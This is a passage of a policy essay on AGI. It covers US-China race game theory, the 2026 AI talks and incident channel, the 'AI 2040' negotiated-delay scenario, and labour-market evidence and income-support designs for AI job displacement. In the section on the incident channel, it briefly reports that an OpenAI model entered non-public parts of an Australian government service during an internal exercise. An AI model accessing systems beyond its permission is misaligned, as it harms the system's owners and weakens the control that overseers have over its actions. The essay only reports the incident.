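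In this version of the game, the countries can avoid a race if each convinces the other that it isn't racing. That stops working if reaching AGI first is valuable enough. If the payoff for rushing alone is 12 instead of 8, each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be careful is worth little without a way to detect cheating. But suppose two rushed projects would probably end in a loss of control, so that the payoff when both rush is −5 instead of 4. If the payoff for rushing alone is still 8, each country does better by being careful, whatever the other does.

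Much of the argument over racing is about which of these tables is right. Two officials who expect AGI at the same time can disagree completely about racing if only one of them sees AGI as a weapon its owner will control.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the talks that followed as the first between the two governments on AI under this administration. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators took Washington's interest in the talks as evidence that it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

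Most of what the United States and China have agreed in writing about AI came from Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list, puts AI seventh. The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but calls the subject "Super Intelligence".

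The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Had it entered a Chinese military network, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and a quick call from Washington would have been very useful. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes adds that the public statements do not specify who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria the two countries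 could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods is easier to agree to than sharing results because it gives away less. Each government would learn more about the other's timeline from results, but that would calm a race only if what they learned was reassuring. A government that learned its rival was further ahead than it had thought might rush.

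The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions Xi's general remark about human control but not military AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

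| Subject | Published text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' September statements | A detailed agenda that both have published |
| Incident channel | Both governments' September statements | Which incidents count, who staffs it, what follows an alert |
| Human control of AI in general | China's account of Xi's remarks | A joint commitment |
| Human involvement in military action | None, only Bessent's spoken account | Agreed wording and a way to check it |

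Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included that promise in their written accounts, so either could later hold the other to it. The 2026 agreement on military action is much broader, but it doesn't commit either government to specific wording. It also wouldn't slow the development of AGI, since a country can keep people in control of its weapons and still rush to build the most capable model it can.

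### Racing for advantage

A government that expects AGI within a few years can try to reach it first. The best argument for racing is that if the rival is going to rush anyway, being careful alone means losing (the zero in the table). Negele and colleagues, in their paper on Europe, think that countries that deploy AGI successfully could automate much of their labour and research, outproduce their competitors and transform their armed forces. A country with a comfortable lead could also pause for safety tests before its final steps, and might find its rival more willing to negotiate.

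The main objection is that the lead may be too short to use that way. If making a system safe takes a year and the rival is four months behind, the leader has to give up first place or skip two thirds of the work. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues do not expect the winner to have much of a lead, or to slow down on its own to reduce the danger. They also argue that even success would be dangerous, because the few people in charge of the first superintelligent systems would have enormous power over everyone else.

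Racing also has drawbacks if AGI is far off, because the country spends heavily on something it can't yet build and may persuade its rival to do the same. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A government can likewise plan for a Chinese breakthrough, work out how it would notice one, and protect its laboratories from theft, all without a crash programme of its own.

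### Plan A: a negotiated delay

*AI 2040* sets out the opposite response to a short timeline. Its six writers, who include Kokotajlo and Lifland, think that companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. In their Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Developers publish all their AI research, and dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders and then advance slowly together.

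They recommend the deal but don't expect it to happen, although they do predict the effects it would have. They wrote a story because they believe most AI policies look worse once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. That is a good test, and few of the policies in the earlier cases have had to pass it.

Publishing the research directly addresses the problem in the two-player example. If Beijing can see what American laboratories are doing, it has much less reason to imagine that they are close to AGI. Publishing also reduces the reward for rushing, since a rival can copy whatever the leader discovers.

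The obvious objection is that one side might cheat. Suppose rushing alone is worth 12, but inspectors might catch a cheat early enough for the other country to rush too, which leaves both with 4. Cheating is then worth less on average than the 10 from keeping the deal only if the chance of being caught in time is above 25%. Larsen and colleagues add a threat, which they call "mutually assured compute destruction" by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If a country caught cheating would lose its computing power and end up with 0, a 17% chance of being caught is enough. But the threat makes false alarms much more dangerous, because one country could attack another that had kept its word.

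These percentages depend on invented payoffs. Finding a hidden data centre may also be far easier than finding an improved algorithm that runs in a small data centre. The deal's collapse would become more dangerous over time. If it collapsed in 2035, dozens of companies would be close to the frontier instead of a few, and nobody could make the published research secret again.

The deal may also come too late. Kokotajlo himself forecast about a one-in-four chance that AGI would arrive by 2028, a year before the agreement in the scenario. If AGI is far off, the delay would do little harm, since nobody could have built superintelligence before 2040 anyway, but the countries would still have given up their secrets and accepted the risk of a false alarm.

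Plan A requires far more trust than Washington and Beijing have shown. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could agree there on which AI incidents require a warning, which office on each side would respond, and how soon, without telling each other when they expect AGI.

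## Jobs: wait for the data or prepare first

Waiting for evidence looks most reasonable for employment, because the US government can count American jobs every month, while it has to guess how close China is to AGI. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to let workforce policy follow observed effects. Present worries about employment also overlap with worries about AGI. A graduate who can't find an office job in 2026 may be an early case of what AGI would do to most workers, or may just be looking for work in a slow year.

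### What the 2026 studies found

The most detailed evidence comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

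They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more.

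Much of the 19% gap may come from young people taking different jobs rather than losing work. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each start with 100 young workers, and ten people who would have taken exposed jobs take less exposed ones. The totals become 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, although nobody is out of work. In the study, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, though employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%.

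Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their findings descriptive, not causal. The gap between exposed and less exposed occupations shrinks when they account for how much education an occupation requires. The two groups had already diverged somewhat around the pandemic, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Other evidence suggests AI plays a part. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, persists when they exclude technology firms or allow for remote work, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

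French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the difference at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people also left permanent jobs, which made it harder for newcomers to get one. Total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms, so France did not lose 75,000 jobs a year.

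Remote work makes the French result harder to interpret, because the jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out. A firm that stops hiring juniors in Paris might be using AI instead, or it might have found that remote teams struggle to train beginners.

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and few firms have adopted AI. That judgement seems right for the United States as well as for France.

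### The case for waiting

Labour statistics give governments far better evidence on jobs than they have on loss of control or a rival's progress. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors published June's figures in August and keep a set of public indicators up to date. If displacement speeds up, officials will be able to see it within a few months, along with the ages and occupations of the people affected.

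A government that acts before it knows which workers AI will displace may help the wrong people. For years politicians told workers in declining industries to learn to code, but software development is now one of the occupations where people worry most about entry-level jobs. A ministry that had expected AI to replace truck drivers first would have spent its money on middle-aged men with steady work and nothing on young graduates. Mistaken programmes are also hard to close once they have staff and beneficiaries.

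This is a strong argument against choosing in advance which occupations to rescue, but a much weaker one against a benefit that pays anyone who is out of work, because that doesn't require guessing who they will be.

### How long a benefit takes to build

The usual argument against waiting is that governments build benefit systems slowly. Britain's Universal Credit, which merged six benefits into one, became law in 2012. Ministers planned to finish moving claimants to it by 2017, but officials were still moving them in 2025.

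Governments can pay people much faster in an emergency if they accept crude methods. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and many states were paying it within weeks. Congress chose a flat sum partly because old state computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. As a result, many people received more than they had earned at work. The states could move quickly because they already had a system for paying employees who lost their jobs. Self-employed workers, whom that system didn't cover, often waited longer.

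An example shows when lead time matters. Suppose a new benefit takes three years from decision to first payment, and the government decides to build it once AI has displaced 2% of workers. Displacement then rises by one percentage point a year on a slow path, or doubles every year on a fast one. The slow path is about what the economist Daron Acemoglu's view implies. He is sceptical about AI's effect on productivity but thinks 10% displacement within a decade is likely, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. The fast path and the three-year delay are invented.

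| End of year | Displaced workers, slow path | Displaced workers, fast path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 3% | 4% |
| 4 | 4% | 8% |
| 5 | 5% | 16% |

The government decides at the end of year 2 and makes its first payment at the end of year 5, when AI has displaced 5% of workers on the slow path or 16% on the fast path. The figures for the first two years are the same on both paths, so officials could not have known which one they were on, even with better statistics. They could tell by the end of year 3, but if they waited until then to decide, AI would have displaced 32% of workers on the fast path by the time of the first payment.

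Starting at the beginning of year 1 would bring the first payment forward to the end of year 3, with 3% or 4% displaced. A government that had already built the system and needed only six months to switch it on could wait until displacement reached 2% and start paying at 2.5% or 2.8%. Preparing first makes waiting for the data much safer, because the government no longer has to know which path it is on.

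Displacement may also come in bursts. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. Firms could spend several good years learning to do without some of their staff, while labour data still looks reassuring, and then dismiss those workers all at once when sales fall.

### Policies for mild and severe disruption

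Several groups have tried to find economic policies that would work whether job displacement is mild or extreme. Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven in *Economic Policy for AGI*, a July essay for the DeepMind Institute. The four criteria are whether a policy preserves people's agency and democratic power, whether it protects their welfare and makes them resilient, whether it would last across different scenarios, and whether a government could carry it out.

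Durability across scenarios is close to what RAND's analysts mean by robustness. Agency is a less familiar criterion, and it matters more as AI advances. Workers have influence because they can strike and because governments depend on their taxes. People who lived on state payments might have enough money but very little influence.

A Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, recommends a more specific plan, a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. It uses an automated multi-agent evaluation to assess 24 labour, welfare and tax policies in scenarios that range from mild disruption to an economy that hardly needs human labour. An automated evaluation can compare policies consistently, but it isn't evidence of how any of them would work in a real labour market.

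Under a negative income tax, the state pays people whose income is low and reduces the payment as they earn more. If *G* is the payment to someone with no income, *t* the rate of reduction and *y* the person's earnings, the payment is

*G* − *ty*

With a guarantee of $12,000 a year and payments that fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone with no earnings receives $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and payments stop when earnings reach $24,000. Governments don't need a forecast to run the scheme, because spending rises automatically as people lose income. It also covers graduates who have never had a job, and officials don't have to establish whether AI caused a person's low income.

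The guarantee's funding is less robust than its design, because fewer workers have to support more people as jobs disappear. Among 100 adults, if those in work pay for those with no income, the guarantee costs each worker about $630 a year when five people have no income and $8,000 when 40 do. A country where 40% of adults had no income would need to tax something other than wages, such as company profits.

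*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of sharing income that comes mostly from capital. Under universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash. A sovereign wealth fund owns shares on the public's behalf and distributes the dividends, while universal basic capital gives people the shares themselves. Trammell and Ho are mainly concerned with how much control each option gives citizens. Someone who relies on a basic income has to trust future governments to keep paying it, whereas a shareholder can vote on company decisions and receives dividends even if the company moves abroad. They also note that rich countries already support many people who don't work, especially the elderly, so the fear that governments would abandon people without jobs may be too pessimistic.

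A legislature could introduce a basic income after AI began displacing workers, if it could raise the money. A wealth fund has to buy its shares before AI makes them expensive, so it benefits most from an early start. If AGI never came, the public would still own ordinary investments, although it would have borne the risk of a fall in the market.

Retraining can help if AI replaces some occupations and leaves others short of staff, but it does little good if AI can soon do the new job too. Short-time work also depends on the scenario. Under Germany's *Kurzarbeit* scheme, firms cut hours instead of jobs and the state replaces part of the lost pay. This helped Germany avoid a rise in unemployment during the 2008 financial crisis because demand for the workers came back, which may not happen if AI can do their work. The scheme would also do nothing for young people whom firms haven't hired.

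AI companies produced much of this work. Jacobs is an economist and research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Imas is its director of AGI economics. Their employer would pay some of the taxes that might fund these policies and would gain if the public became less afraid of AGI. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) also matches policies to levels of disruption. Amodei would start with expanded unemployment insurance and move to long-term income replacement if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. The proposal includes incentives for firms to displace workers gradually, and this part is more credible because it could reduce an AI company's sales. Governments should use this research, but they need their own estimates of who would pay.

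### RAND's economic games

*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026) summarises 26 games from RAND's "Day After AGI" series, played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society who might have to manage such a crisis. The games used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and one about business and civil society.

Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. Sytsma and his co-authors conclude that such disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. The players identified capabilities and "playbooks" (response plans prepared in advance) that they thought a government would need if the economy, public trust and technical control were all in danger.

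Like RAND's other exercises, these games are better for finding missing tools than for predicting what AGI will do. A finance official who has to get money to five million people by the end of the month soon learns whether any agency has their bank details. The government would need the same details in a pandemic or an ordinary economic crash.

### What governments have in place

Most benefits designed specifically for AI displacement are still proposals. For example, Robert Litan estimates the cost of insurance for workers displaced by AI in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by Brookings. Governments have enacted and funded mostly general support that predates concern about AGI, such as unemployment insurance and short-time work. Singapore, which had long avoided unemployment benefits, began in 2025 to pay up to S$6,000 over six months to lower-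 and middle-income people who lose their jobs involuntarily. These payments can help workers displaced by AI without requiring them to prove that AI was the cause.

Leaving out the cause of job losses is sensible. The United States used to run a separate programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, and the Labor Department had to decide in each case whether trade had contributed to the losses. That would be harder with AI, because a firm that stops hiring junior accountants may not itself know how much software influenced the decision.

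General unemployment insurance often doesn't cover people entering the labour market, the group the 2026 studies found was harmed. In most American states, people qualify through their earnings in an earlier job, so a graduate who has never been hired gets nothing. Making the benefit larger or longer would do little for that graduate. Governments could extend some support to new entrants now, and this would be worth considering even if AI turned out to have played no part in the fall in hiring.

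### Would automatic triggers work?

An automatic economic trigger expands a benefit when a statistic passes a set level, without a new vote. It suits elected governments because voters reward relief more than prevention, and a trigger lets a legislature approve the relief in advance. It also avoids the delay caused by politicians arguing over whether a downturn is serious.

The United States has had an automatic trigger for extra unemployment benefits since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme normally adds up to 13 weeks of payments when a state's insured unemployment rate, which counts people claiming regular benefits, averages at least 5% over 13 weeks. The rate must also be at least 20% higher than the average for the same period in the previous two years. States can adopt an alternative trigger based on total unemployment.

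That design would work badly for AI displacement. Suppose a state's insured rate rises from 5% to 5.5% and then 6% over two years. The third figure is only 14% above the average of the first two, so the extra benefits don't start. A slow, permanent rise may never meet the second condition. The insured rate can also fall while people remain out of work, because they drop out of the count when their regular benefits run out. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer looked high compared with earlier years, so Congress temporarily let states compare the rate with three earlier years instead of two.

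National figures could also hide a severe problem in a small group. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 3% of the workforce and a fifth of them lost their jobs, unemployment would rise by at most 0.6 percentage points.

A better trigger would compare the present with a fixed period, such as the years before ChatGPT, and track the share of each age group that is employed, which also accounts for people who were never hired. It should probably track pay too, because a government that watched only employment or only pay could miss the first effects. Imas expects AI's effects to show up in wages before employment, whereas Brynjolfsson and his co-authors have so far found changes in employment but not in base pay.

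False alarms are less of a problem here than with security triggers. An ordinary recession would trigger the same benefits, but people who lose their jobs in one need money too. A trigger for a measure aimed at AI companies needs more care. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) proposes an index of job disruption that would trigger a tax on corporate equity. The tax would raise money when revenue from wage taxes falls, but companies would have a strong incentive to dispute the index, and a recession could impose the tax on firms that were already losing money.

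A negative income tax doesn't depend on national statistics, because each person's own income determines the payment. But if the tax office learns about income only from annual returns, someone who loses a job in January could wait more than a year for the money. Monthly payroll reporting would solve this for people with employers, and a government could set it up well before deciding how generous the payments should be.

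Automatic benefits would work for a modest rise in displacement, and for the first months of a fast rise if the payment system already existed. They could not support a large part of the population permanently, because that would require new taxes and a decision about who owns the capital. On the fast path in the example, if a benefit started at 2.5 years and paid each person for one year, the first recipients would lose their payments when about 6% of workers were displaced, and that share would still be doubling every year.
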